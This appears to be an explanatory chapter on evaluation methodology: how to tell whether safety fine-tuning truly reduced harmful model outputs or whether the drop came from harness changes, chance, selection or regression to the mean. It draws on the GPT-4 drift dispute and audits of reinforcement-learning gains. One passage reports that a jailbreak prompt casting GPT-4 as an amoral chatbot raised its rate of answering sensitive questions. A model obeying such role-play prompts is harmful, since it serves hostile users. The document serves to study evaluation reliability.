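# Attributing Behavior Changes to Safety Fine-Tuning Rather Than to Measurement Artifacts

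## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning made a model safer?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, meant to reduce a harmful or dishonest behavior such as inventing sources or explaining how to commit a crime. Developers usually test the model before and after this training and report the drop in bad answers as the result. Attribution means working out how much of that drop the training caused, since a reworded prompt, a change in the scoring program or chance can also lower the measured number of bad answers. Social scientists have long faced the same problem with school programs and public policies, and much of the method for handling it comes from them. In AI, the 2023 public argument over whether GPT-4 was getting worse is a good first case. It was mostly about lost skill, but the same mistakes can make a model look safer than it is.

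### The GPT-4 dispute

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered to software developers in March and June 2023. ChatGPT ran on these two models at the time. On 500 questions, each asking whether a different number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted code and checks it, the share of GPT-4's answers that passed exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Users had been complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse, and press reports such as Matsakis (2023), in *ChatGPT's performance is declining in some areas*, presented the numbers as further evidence for their complaints.

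Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking any of them. They then tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers from the same range, excluding any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. GPT-4's apparent collapse in arithmetic was largely a change in its default guess.

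Their objection to the programming result was simpler. The June version had put its code inside formatting marks that chat windows use to display programs. LeetCode's checker rejected the answers because of these marks, and Chen and colleagues had not looked at whether the code inside was right.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper. With the marks removed, GPT-4's pass rate *rose* from 52% to 70% between March and June. On the arithmetic task, accuracy on a new set of 500 primes and 500 composites fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The 84% is well above guessing, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the versions were equally awful. The choice of composites probably explains part of the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of the composites in that range are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every easy one.

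The other part is that the June version mostly ignored the request to work step by step, with replies averaging 3.9 characters against 638.3 in March. When Chen and colleagues dropped that request from the prompt, the gap shrank to 59.6% for March against 51.0% for June. On a second arithmetic task, the March version scored 83.6% against June's 35.2% with the request, and 27.0% against 32.0% without it.

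So the one finding that held up was that GPT-4's behavior had changed a lot. Nobody had shown that its capability had declined. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. When the June model answers "No" without working through the problem, its answer is no evidence of what it could do if it did work through it. Claims about safety fine-tuning are mostly claims about behavior, so the developer doesn't have to prove that a harmful ability is gone. But because behavior depends on the prompt, these claims can easily fail when the prompt changes.

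### Models, harnesses and judges

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training, which takes months for the largest models, produces a system that continues text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is far cheaper. The developer trains the model further on a smaller body of examples or graded answers, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Narayanan and Kapoor say that fine-tuning can both bring out capabilities and suppress them. Below, the *starting model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the *treated model* is the model after it. A *training run* is one execution of a training recipe. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the data, produce two different models.

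The *harness* runs a model on a test and turns its text into a score. It includes the prompts and templates, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, any tools the model may use, and the code that extracts and scores its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses separate names for the software that runs a test and the software that lets a model act as an agent, but here *harness* means both. The *judge* is the part of the harness that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. It can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. LeetCode's checker was the judge in the programming test.

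The *failure rate* is the share of examined answers that the judge marks as failures. Chen and colleagues also ran a safety test of this kind, writing 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly and reading every reply themselves. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June, so its failure rate fell from 21% to 5%.

### A claim about causes

To say that training "made" a model safer is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the training. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give this comparison an exact form. They call the full set of controllable training choices the recipe, ψ. A change to the recipe is the treatment, *a*, and the property of interest is the outcome, *y*. The recipe-specific treatment effect is then

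τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

where *y*(*a*) is the outcome with the treatment, *y*(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe, and E stands for the average over whatever randomness remains. With safety fine-tuning as the treatment and the failure rate as the outcome, a successful treatment has a negative τ.

The effect is specific to one recipe, so the same safety data may make one starting model much safer and another only slightly safer. It is also an average over training runs, so a single lucky run does not establish it. König and colleagues list random seeds as part of a recipe, which, read strictly, would make the effect specific to one seed. But a developer who wants to know whether a method works should average over seeds.

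We can observe only one of the two outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot also have spent that year on the old one. Even flicking a light switch to see its effect requires assuming that the lamp would otherwise have stayed as it was.

A developer can save a copy of the starting model and test it later with its weights unchanged. To measure what the whole fine-tuning run changed compared with doing nothing, the saved copy's behavior is a very good stand-in for how the model would have behaved without fine-tuning.

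The checkpoint from just before safety fine-tuning is a poorer stand-in for the comparison that other questions require. If the developer goes on training after the safety stage, the comparison is with the final model as it would have been if the safety stage had been skipped and every later stage carried out, and nobody has that model. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define the effect of a training stage this way in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* and estimate it without retraining, by approximating how the effect of each update in the stage would have carried through later training. If the claim is about the safety examples in particular, the comparison is with a model that had just as much further training on something else, which exists only if someone trains it.

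Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things are stable enough for an earlier measurement to stand in for the missing one. The other is to give up on the single case and compare averages between treated and untreated units. König and colleagues' ideal experiment takes the second approach, training many models with the treatment and many without it. They consider this out of reach for the largest training runs, but fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training, so the objection is weaker for fine-tuning.

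### What the observed difference contains

Suppose that each measured failure rate is the model's real failure rate, plus an error that the harness makes on that model, plus luck. Subtracting the starting model's measured rate from the treated model's gives

observed difference = true effect + measurement difference + chance

The true effect, τ, is the average change in real behavior that the recipe produces. It includes everything the fine-tuning did to the outcome, even through side effects unrelated to the safety examples, such as shorter answers.

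The measurement difference is the harness's error on the treated model minus its error on the starting model. Equal errors cancel out, so a crude test can still support a sound comparison. The errors can differ because the harness changed between the tests, for example through a new prompt or a newer judge, or because the same harness suited one model better than the other, as LeetCode's checker did.

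The programming result shows how large this term can be. Stripping the marks made no difference to the March score but added 60 percentage points to the June score, so the observed change of −42 points consists of an 18-point gain in working code and a measurement difference of −60 points. The gain is only nine problems out of fifty and could be due to chance.

An unchanged harness can also produce a gain. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a program that looks up Wikipedia passages to answer questions, and its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not read the reply because it was in the wrong format. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes the same kind of problem in a newer model tested by Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer. The model had started limiting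 the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared.

Chance has several sources. The test questions are only a sample of those one might have asked, a model can answer the same question differently on a second try, and the treated model comes from one training run that may have turned out better or worse than most. Chen and colleagues measured the variation between tries. On a set of opinion-poll questions, two passes with the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two passes with the June version on 7.0%, while the two versions disagreed with each other on 27%, so the change was much larger than the variation between tries. However, repeating a test doesn't measure the variation between training runs, and they had only one model for each date.

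### Four kinds of validity

Most social scientists classify errors of this sort using the scheme in Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*. Campbell had separated internal from external validity in 1957, and he and Cook extended the scheme to four kinds of validity in 1979. König and colleagues have adapted it to AI models. Shadish and colleagues treat validity as a property of conclusions, never of methods, so the same experiment can support one conclusion well and another badly.

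*Statistical validity* concerns whether treatment and outcome really vary together, and how strongly. GPT-4's drop from 21 answered questions to 5 is fairly solid, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 25 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-3.5 became less conservative is based on a net change of only six questions, from 2 answered to 8 in the same test.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the treatment caused the change or the change would have happened anyway. If a developer releases a fine-tuned model together with a new standing instruction to admit uncertainty, and the model fabricates less, the drop may be real but caused entirely by the instruction.

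*Construct validity* concerns whether a test measures what the report says it measures. If a fabrication test counts every answer without a false statement as a success, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score, and reporting that score as "greater honesty" would be misleading. The test of 500 primes has the same flaw, because a model can get every item right by always giving the same reply. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it should not, to address this flaw. The term "safety training" needs the same scrutiny, since an update that a company describes that way may contain much else.

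In the programming test, even what counts as an error depends on how the outcome is named. The formatting marks are noise if the outcome is "writes correct code", but the drop to 10% was real behavior if the outcome is "obeys the instruction to give code only". The prompt did contain that instruction, and Chen and colleagues defended calling the drop a problem on that ground.

An effect has *external validity* if it holds elsewhere. Chen and colleagues repeated their 100 sensitive questions inside a well-known jailbreak, a prompt with instructions to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. The improvement carried over, but the June rate was about six times the 5% measured without the jailbreak, so the 5% figure was a poor estimate of the failure rate to expect from hostile users. König and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for whether an effect found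 with one training recipe, such as a small model's, holds for the recipe of interest. Safety claims need the broader sense used by Shadish and colleagues, which also covers other settings and measures.

These terms have begun to appear in official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside testers. The guide tells them to use the same scoring criteria and judges for every model they compare. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. However, the guide is mainly about capability. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most claims about safety fine-tuning rely on such tests.

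### Three claims of rising strength

"Fine-tuning made the model safer" can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

The weakest version of the claim is that the fine-tuned model had a lower failure rate than the starting model under this test harness. Anyone can confirm this by running the test again. It is true for GPT-4 on the 100 sensitive questions.

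A stronger claim is that the model now does the harmful thing less often, and that the lower number is not a result of how it was measured. To support this claim, a developer has to show that differences in measurement are small and that chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for GPT-4 is reasonably good. Both versions got the same questions, and people read the replies, so formatting marks could not have misled the judge, although human readers can also treat two models' answers unequally. The claim covers little beyond direct answers to those 100 questions.

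The strongest claim is that the safety content of the training caused the fall. Chen and colleagues moved toward this claim when they wrote that OpenAI had likely deployed "a stronger safety layer" in June. That was a guess, and their other results allow for other explanations. The June version had become terse across several unrelated tasks and had stopped following many simple instructions. It also declined most opinion-poll questions, answering 22.1% of them, compared with 97.6% for the March version. A broad shift toward short, noncommittal replies would lower the count of answered sensitive questions whether or not anyone had trained the model on safety. Separating these explanations requires a placebo fine-tune, a copy of the starting model that gets the same kind of training without the safety examples. Chen and colleagues had no such model, and they could not make one because OpenAI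 had not disclosed what it changed between March and June.

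## How can a model look improved when nothing about it has changed?

The simplest way to evaluate a teaching method is to test a class before and after teaching with it. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, wrote this plan as O₁ X O₂, where each O is an observation and X is the treatment, and introduced it as a "bad example". They listed many reasons besides the teaching why scores can rise between the two tests. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, revised the list. Seven of its entries matter here: history, maturation, testing, instrumentation, selection, attrition and regression to the mean.

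A developer who tests a model, fine-tunes it and tests it again is following the same plan as the teacher. Campbell and Stanley accepted this plan for much laboratory work in the physical sciences, because a physicist can shut out nearly all outside influences. A developer who runs a saved copy of a model on their own computers has more control than the teacher and almost as much as the physicist. Some of the seven threats therefore almost disappear for models, but regression to the mean is as serious as it was in schools.

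### Events, aging and practice

*History* means outside events between the two tests. France fell during a 1940 classroom study in which students read Nazi propaganda, and Campbell and Stanley thought the news explained the students' change in attitude better than the reading did. News doesn't change a model's stored weights, but a model that searches the web is exposed to it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% and the older GPT-5.2 scored 65.8%. The models were tested on different dates, and in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI attributes the difference to changes in the model, the search system and the internet. Running both models in the same week would have removed most of this uncertainty.

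*Maturation* is change that comes with the passage of time. Osborn (2024), in *Quasi-experimental designs*, gives the example of a treatment for sprained ankles that seems to work because most ankles heal within four weeks anyway. A fixed set of weights doesn't mature, but a hosted model can change when its owner updates it under the same name. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. Such changes are abrupt and happen whenever the owner chooses, so a tester can't project them forward the way a psychologist can project a child's growth.

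*Testing* is the effect that taking one test has on the score in the next. Campbell and Stanley put the gain at three to five IQ points for people new to intelligence tests. *Limitations of the pre-post design* describes a 2006 study by Bishop and colleagues in which children with severe language problems played a computer game that trained comprehension. Their test scores rose, but the scores of an untrained group rose just as much, so the likely explanation is practice at taking the test.

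A language model doesn't learn from answering test questions, unless the product around it stores past conversations. But a developer can still give it practice by letting test prompts into the training data. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation program that keeps its prompts secret so that vendors can't optimize for them. Schools can detect a practice effect by giving both tests to an untrained class, but testing the saved starting model won't detect this kind of practice, because that model never saw the leaked prompts. Detecting it requires new prompts.

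### Instruments, groups and dropouts

*Instrumentation* is a change in the measuring device, such as a scale's spring stretching with use. For models, the device is the harness. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer from screenshots. It later reported 74.0% for the same model, after adding a setting that keeps the screenshots at their original resolution. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, which is one point above the newer figure but looks like a ten-point gain if compared with the older one.

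OpenAI used the newer figure in its comparison. It also recomputed older models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after changing how it runs the test. A developer that adopts a new judge can do the same, provided that the old model still exists.

*Selection* means that the groups differed before the treatment began. Shadish and colleagues describe a remedial program for children whose parents volunteered them. Those parents may also read to their children more, so the children might have done better even without the program. Selection is not a problem when comparing a treated model with its starting model, because the two begin as exact copies. It is a problem when someone compares models with different ancestry and attributes the difference to safety training. It also affects complaint rates from real users, because they choose which model gets their hardest questions.

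*Attrition* is the loss of participants. In a trial that compared family therapy with discussion groups for drug addiction, the participants with the worst prospects were more likely to quit the discussion groups, which could make those groups look more effective than they were. In model testing, answers go missing instead, because a request times out, a filter blocks the reply, or the extraction code can't find an answer in it.

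Suppose the starting model and the treated model each fail on 200 of 1,000 prompts. The harness can't parse 100 of the treated model's answers, and 60 of those are failures. If the developer drops the unparsed answers, the treated model has 140 failures in 900, and its failure rate seems to have fallen from 20% to 15.6%.

Researchers often can't recover data from people who leave a study, but a missing model answer is usually still in a log file. If it isn't, the developer can count all the missing answers first as failures and then as passes, which here gives a range of 14% to 24%. Campbell and Stanley preferred to keep every student who took both tests, including those who skipped the lessons. The equivalent rule is to keep every prompt sent to the model in the denominator.

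### Regression to the mean

Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again. Campbell and Stanley showed this with invented scores for a class that learned nothing between two tests. The class averaged 10 both times, and the correlation between the tests was 0.5. Students who scored 7 on the first test averaged 8.5 on the second, halfway back to the class average. A very low score usually reflects both weak ability and bad luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the second test.

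The effect also appears when students are grouped by their second score. Those who scored 7 on the second test averaged 8.5 on the first, as though they had gotten worse. No teaching method can explain both this apparent decline and the apparent improvement.

The effect can occur even when the instrument is accurate. Scales weigh people almost perfectly, but Shadish and colleagues point out that people tend to join a weight-control clinic just after a surge in weight, and many would lose some of it anyway. Osborn describes a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut that followed an unusually high rate of road deaths. Deaths fell afterward, but some of the fall may have been a return to normal. Similarly, if a developer begins a round of safety fine-tuning because of one alarming test result and the next result is better, some of the improvement may be a return to normal.

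Luck affects a language model's test results because the model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can fail on a prompt once and handle it well the next time. Developers also often choose safety prompts for their extreme results. When nearly every model passes a general test, developers can no longer use it to measure progress, so they collect prompts that current models get wrong. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use, around cases that its existing models handled poorly. It warns that the error rates on this set do not represent ordinary traffic.

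### A worked example

A model might fail 40% of the time on one group of 500 prompts and 2% of the time on another 500, for an overall failure rate of 21%. If the developer runs each prompt once and keeps only the prompts on which the model fails, about 200 will come from the first group and 10 from the second. The model's failure rate on these 210 prompts in that run is 100% because the developer kept only failures.

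Now the developer runs the same model on the same 210 prompts with the same harness. The expected number of failures is 40% of 200 plus 2% of 10, or about 80. The measured failure rate falls from 100% to 38% with no training between the two runs.

The 790 prompts that the model passed include 300 weak ones, so a second run produces about 130 failures among them. Their failure rate rises from zero to 16%, while the total across all prompts is still 210 failures.

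In general, let *m* be the average failure rate over the whole pool and *r* the correlation between two runs of the unchanged model over the same prompts. Then

expected retest failure rate = *m* + *r*(1 − *m*)

In the example, *m* is 0.21 and *r* is about 0.22, which gives a retest failure rate of 0.38. If every prompt either always failed or always passed, *r* would be 1 and the retest failure rate would be 100% again. If all prompts were equally likely to fail, *r* would be 0 and the rate would drop to the pool average.

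A test set made only of old failures also can't detect new ones. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) tracks these as "negative flips", cases that the old model passes and the new one fails. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), on the automatic retraining of small models, pairs a set of each model's failures with a set of cases it got right. This helps, but it doesn't eliminate regression to the mean. If the two sets held equal numbers of failures and passes from the example above, the unchanged model would appear to have fixed 62% of its failures and lost only 16% of its passes.

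A developer can avoid most of the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable next word. The unchanged model then fails on nearly all 210 prompts again. But many of those failures were narrow, and almost any further training will turn some of them into passes. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* reports that models fine-tuned with different random seeds can differ in which cases they get right. So even training on cooking recipes might appear to fix a fair number of safety failures while causing new ones on other prompts.

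### Running the old model again

Most developers rerun the old model on the selected prompts instead of wrongly using 100% as the baseline. The comparison is still biased, because the prompts come from areas where that particular model was weak.

Suppose a successor has the same 21% overall failure rate and the same number of weak prompts, 500, but shares only half of them with the old model. On the 210 selected prompts, the old model fails 38% of the time and the successor 21%. The successor looks 45% safer, although the two models fail equally often over the full pool.

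Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias in 18 language models. They filtered four question sets, each time removing the questions that were easy for one chosen model. When they ranked the models on the remaining questions, the model used for filtering usually fell several places and never rose. They saw signs of the same bias in questions that people had written to fool a particular model, though only two of the 18 models had been targeted this way. The same arithmetic applies to a modern chatbot, but the size of the effect may be quite different, because these were small models doing classification and multiple-choice tasks.

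Phang and colleagues also found that filtering against stronger models left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. This is a concern for anyone who collects model failures, because some will be debatable calls or mistakes by the judge, and those may disappear on a retest too.

OpenAI has tested new models for factual errors on test sets collected from earlier models' failures. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026 for everyday use in ChatGPT, replaced GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI reported that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on one test set, which consisted of conversations that users of "prior models" had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI had used the same kind of set for GPT-5.4, whose individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2.

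These figures compare two models' answers, so they don't contain the crude fall from 100%. The size of the subtler bias depends on which models the users were complaining about, and OpenAI doesn't give that breakdown. If most of the complaints were about GPT-5.3 Instant, the comparison favors GPT-5.5 Instant in the way described above, but the bias is probably smaller if they were mostly about older models.

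Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on a separate set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI describes by subject and difficulty, not by user complaints. This was a larger gain than on the flagged conversations. Selection is also a poor explanation for the declines reported in the system card, because prompts chosen for older models' failures should make a newer model look better. On the Production Benchmarks, the share of acceptable answers fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content, and both declines were statistically significant.

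### Remedies

The cleanest remedy is to draw fresh prompts from the same source, without looking at how any model does on them. Campbell and Stanley note that a group chosen for reasons unrelated to its scores is much less likely to regress, even if its average is extreme. In the worked example, a fresh sample would show a failure rate of about 21% both before and after. The program in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* aims to keep 65% of its test set the same from one round to the next. It locks that core before each run and doesn't change it in response to the models' performance. Fresh samples work less well for rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 prompts, a fresh sample of 1,000 will usually contain no failures, which is why developers search for them deliberately.

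Shadish and colleagues suggest averaging the selection measure over several occasions. For a model, this means running every prompt several times before deciding which to keep. The table compares different screening rules on the 1,000 prompts from the worked example, with the model unchanged throughout.

| Screening rule | Prompts kept | Failure rate during screening | Failure rate on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
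| Keep everything | 1,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Failed its only run | 210 | 100% | 38% |
| Failed both of two runs | 80 | 100% | 40% |
| Failed at least two of ten runs | 485 | 41% | 39% |

Requiring two failures out of two hardly helps, because the rule still selects only prompts that failed every time. Ten runs per prompt nearly eliminate the false improvement. They also find most of the weak prompts, whereas a single run misses 300 of the 500, but they take ten times as much compute. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to reduce the number of runs by using a prompt's wording and its similarity to other prompts to predict which apparently safe prompts are worth running more times.

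Shadish and colleagues describe a method that takes less work and uses three measurements. The researcher uses the first to select cases and the second as the baseline, then applies the treatment and takes the third. A developer who saved the starting model can do this in an afternoon by discarding the screening results and running that model again on the selected prompts, which gives a baseline of 38%. This method doesn't remove the bias against the old model.

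To deal with that bias, the developer can keep every prompt on which either model fails. In the two-model example, this yields about 376 prompts, and both models fail on 29% of them in a fresh run. Both models must exist before the test set is built, so the developer can't fix the prompts in advance. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering against a diverse group of models, though they note that this takes more resources and would still favor disputed questions.

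Another option is to select prompts that a model outside the comparison handles badly. OpenAI's test for gender stereotypes uses more than 600 prompts that often drew biased answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. OpenAI found no meaningful difference between GPT-5.5 Instant and its two predecessors on this test. Models closely related to the one used for selection may still be at a disadvantage.

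The most complete remedy is a comparison group that goes through the same selection. Campbell and Stanley's version randomly assigns students from the same extreme pool to treatment and control, so that both groups regress equally. For a model, the developer tests a placebo fine-tune on the same selected prompts. If the treated model fails on 15% of them and the placebo on 35%, only the 20-point gap is evidence that the safety data had an effect, even though both rates fell from 100%. Because both models start from the same model, the selection biases their failure rates about equally, provided that the two rounds of training changed the weights by similar amounts.

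Campbell and Stanley warn that researchers often use the control group to establish the average effect but ignore it when they look at subgroups. These researchers then find that the weakest students gained the most, which regression to the mean would produce by itself. A developer who reports that safety training helped most in the worst-scoring categories needs to show that the placebo's scores in those categories did not also rise.

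## How often have reported training gains shrunk on re-examination?

Researchers who re-examine published training gains often find them smaller than reported, and sometimes find no gain. Most of these audits concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The problems are usually mathematical, and a program can check the final answers, so these gains should be among the easiest to measure correctly.

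Nobody knows how often gains shrink in general, because auditors tend to pick popular or surprising papers and mostly test small models, which take less compute to run. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a census of studies on self-improving AI systems, comes closest to a count. It compares the scores that guided each system's development with scores from a separate check. Of the 90 studies it labels "strong", 64 did not report enough for the comparison. In 22 of the other 26, the gain carried over to the separate check only partly or not at all. Those 26 may not be typical, since researchers have more reason to report both scores when they disagree. A few of the cases also concerned a baseline or a discarded version instead of the proposed method.

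Auditors have traced inflated gains to weak baselines, unequal budgets, chance, contamination and software errors. Many of these gains have more than one cause.

### Weak baselines

In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked the baselines, or starting scores, from which seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning measured their gains. Without running any models, they compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in the model's official release or in a standardized re-test by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

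One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 28.8 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. The paper reported a starting score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Measured from the higher figure, the gain is about 14 points with rewards for correct answers and only about 6 with random rewards.

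Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reported that training on a single problem raised a smaller Qwen model from 36.0% to 73.6% on the same test. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model, which would cut the gain from 38 points to 22.

These subtractions use a starting score from one harness and a trained score from another. If the better harness would also have raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gain was correct. Chandak and colleagues would have needed to run both models in the same harness to rule this out, but they had only the published numbers. Their evidence supports their more careful conclusion, that the size of the improvement is unclear in most of these papers, but it doesn't show that the improvement was zero.

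Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, avoided this problem by testing the models themselves. The usual chat template, the fixed text wrapped around each question, probably lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only matched the score the untrained model already got without the template.

Wang and colleagues examine a similar objection in an appendix to their paper. The untrained small model often repeated itself at the end of an answer, and it put its final answer in the expected box only about 60% of the time. They tried rewarding the model for giving any final answer that the program could read, whether right or wrong. This raised the score from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded correct answers to the same problem. So about four-fifths of the gain required no information about which answers were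 right.

The rest of the gain is harder to dismiss, because the untrained model really was giving fewer correct answers under that prompt. Wang and colleagues also had another language model look for the correct answer anywhere in the text, boxed or not, and the scores it gave closely matched the program's. But a better prompt could correct much of this shortfall without training. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the single problem with a worked solution before each question, its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on that problem.

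In other cases, the starting model gives the right answer but the harness misses it. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored stored answers from four pairs of starting and trained models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with answer-reading programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with a program that also recognized answers stated outside the box. Pooled over all the comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from where the trained models wrote their answers. The share was 77% when language models independently read the answers.

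The share was only 2% for a larger pair of 32-billion-parameter models, because that starting model already used the box when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and paired some of the programs with tests their developers hadn't used them for, so the 82% is not an estimate of how much any published gain would shrink.

A starting model can also be at a disadvantage because it has had less practice with the type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating because it requires only training on similar tasks, not on the test questions. When they gave every model the same task-specific practice before comparing them, much of the apparent superiority of newer models disappeared. Lyu describes a 2026 study by Wang and Heckel in which the gap between starting and fine-tuned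 models largely disappeared after both received this kind of practice.

### Unequal budgets

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a recurring pattern in which researchers give the trained model more attempts at each problem than the starting model, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has an 83% chance of passing if it gets eight attempts and needs only one success.

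Length limits can distort a comparison as well, because a score under a length limit mixes finishing within the limit with being right (*What Outcome RL Buys*, 2026). This can also hide a gain. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), Xu, Yan and colleagues trained a model on a stronger model's answers, and it picked up the stronger model's wordy style. The share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made their most effective training method look like the most destructive.

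Tu and colleagues re-tested seven published models with matched settings. They gave each model 32 attempts at every problem, checked all the answers with the same checker and averaged the results. The table compares their results with the published scores. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, and the other tests are also sets of mathematics problems.

| Trained model | Test | Published score (%) | Re-test (%) | Difference |
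|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 48.13 | 45.62 | −2.51 |
| | AIME 2025 | 33.33 | 33.85 | +0.52 |
| | AMC 2023 | 79.29 | 85.70 | +6.41 |
| | MATH | 91.89 | 92.01 | +0.12 |
| | Minerva | 47.98 | 39.27 | −8.71 |
| | Olympiad | 60.22 | 64.56 | +4.34 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | AIME 2024 | 78.60 | 77.29 | −1.31 |
| | AIME 2025 | 67.40 | 66.04 | −1.36 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.00 | 51.56 | +1.56 |
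| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.70 | 30.94 | −15.76 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.33 | 31.46 | −7.87 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.10 | 38.54 | −4.56 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.60 | 66.46 | −6.14 |
| | AMC 2023 | 89.00 | 93.59 | +4.59 |

Eight of the fourteen scores fell and six rose, with an average drop of about two points. On AIME 2024, six of the seven scores fell, and the average drop was about five points. On the other tests, five of the seven scores rose, and the average barely changed.

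The table compares trained models with their own published scores, so it doesn't show how much any gain over a starting model shrank. Tu and colleagues warn that some of the published scores were averaged differently, and they treat the table as evidence that scores depend on the test settings.

For safety claims, the number of attempts matters at least as much. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten independent attempts is about 40%. A developer who compared one model's rate per answer with another's rate per ten answers could report almost any change.

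### Chance

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a model that gets one or two more right by chance can appear to have improved. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the same tests with different random seeds and found that scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points on the smallest test sets. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

They then re-tested published models on one type of rented machine with one testing program. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and ran the three smallest tests ten times and the others three times. Nine of the models were further-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Only one of the nine, DeepScaleR, improved clearly across the tests. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the starting model. Two others improved modestly,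 mainly on AIME 2024. Two of the nine had been trained to give shorter answers, which should not be expected to raise their scores.

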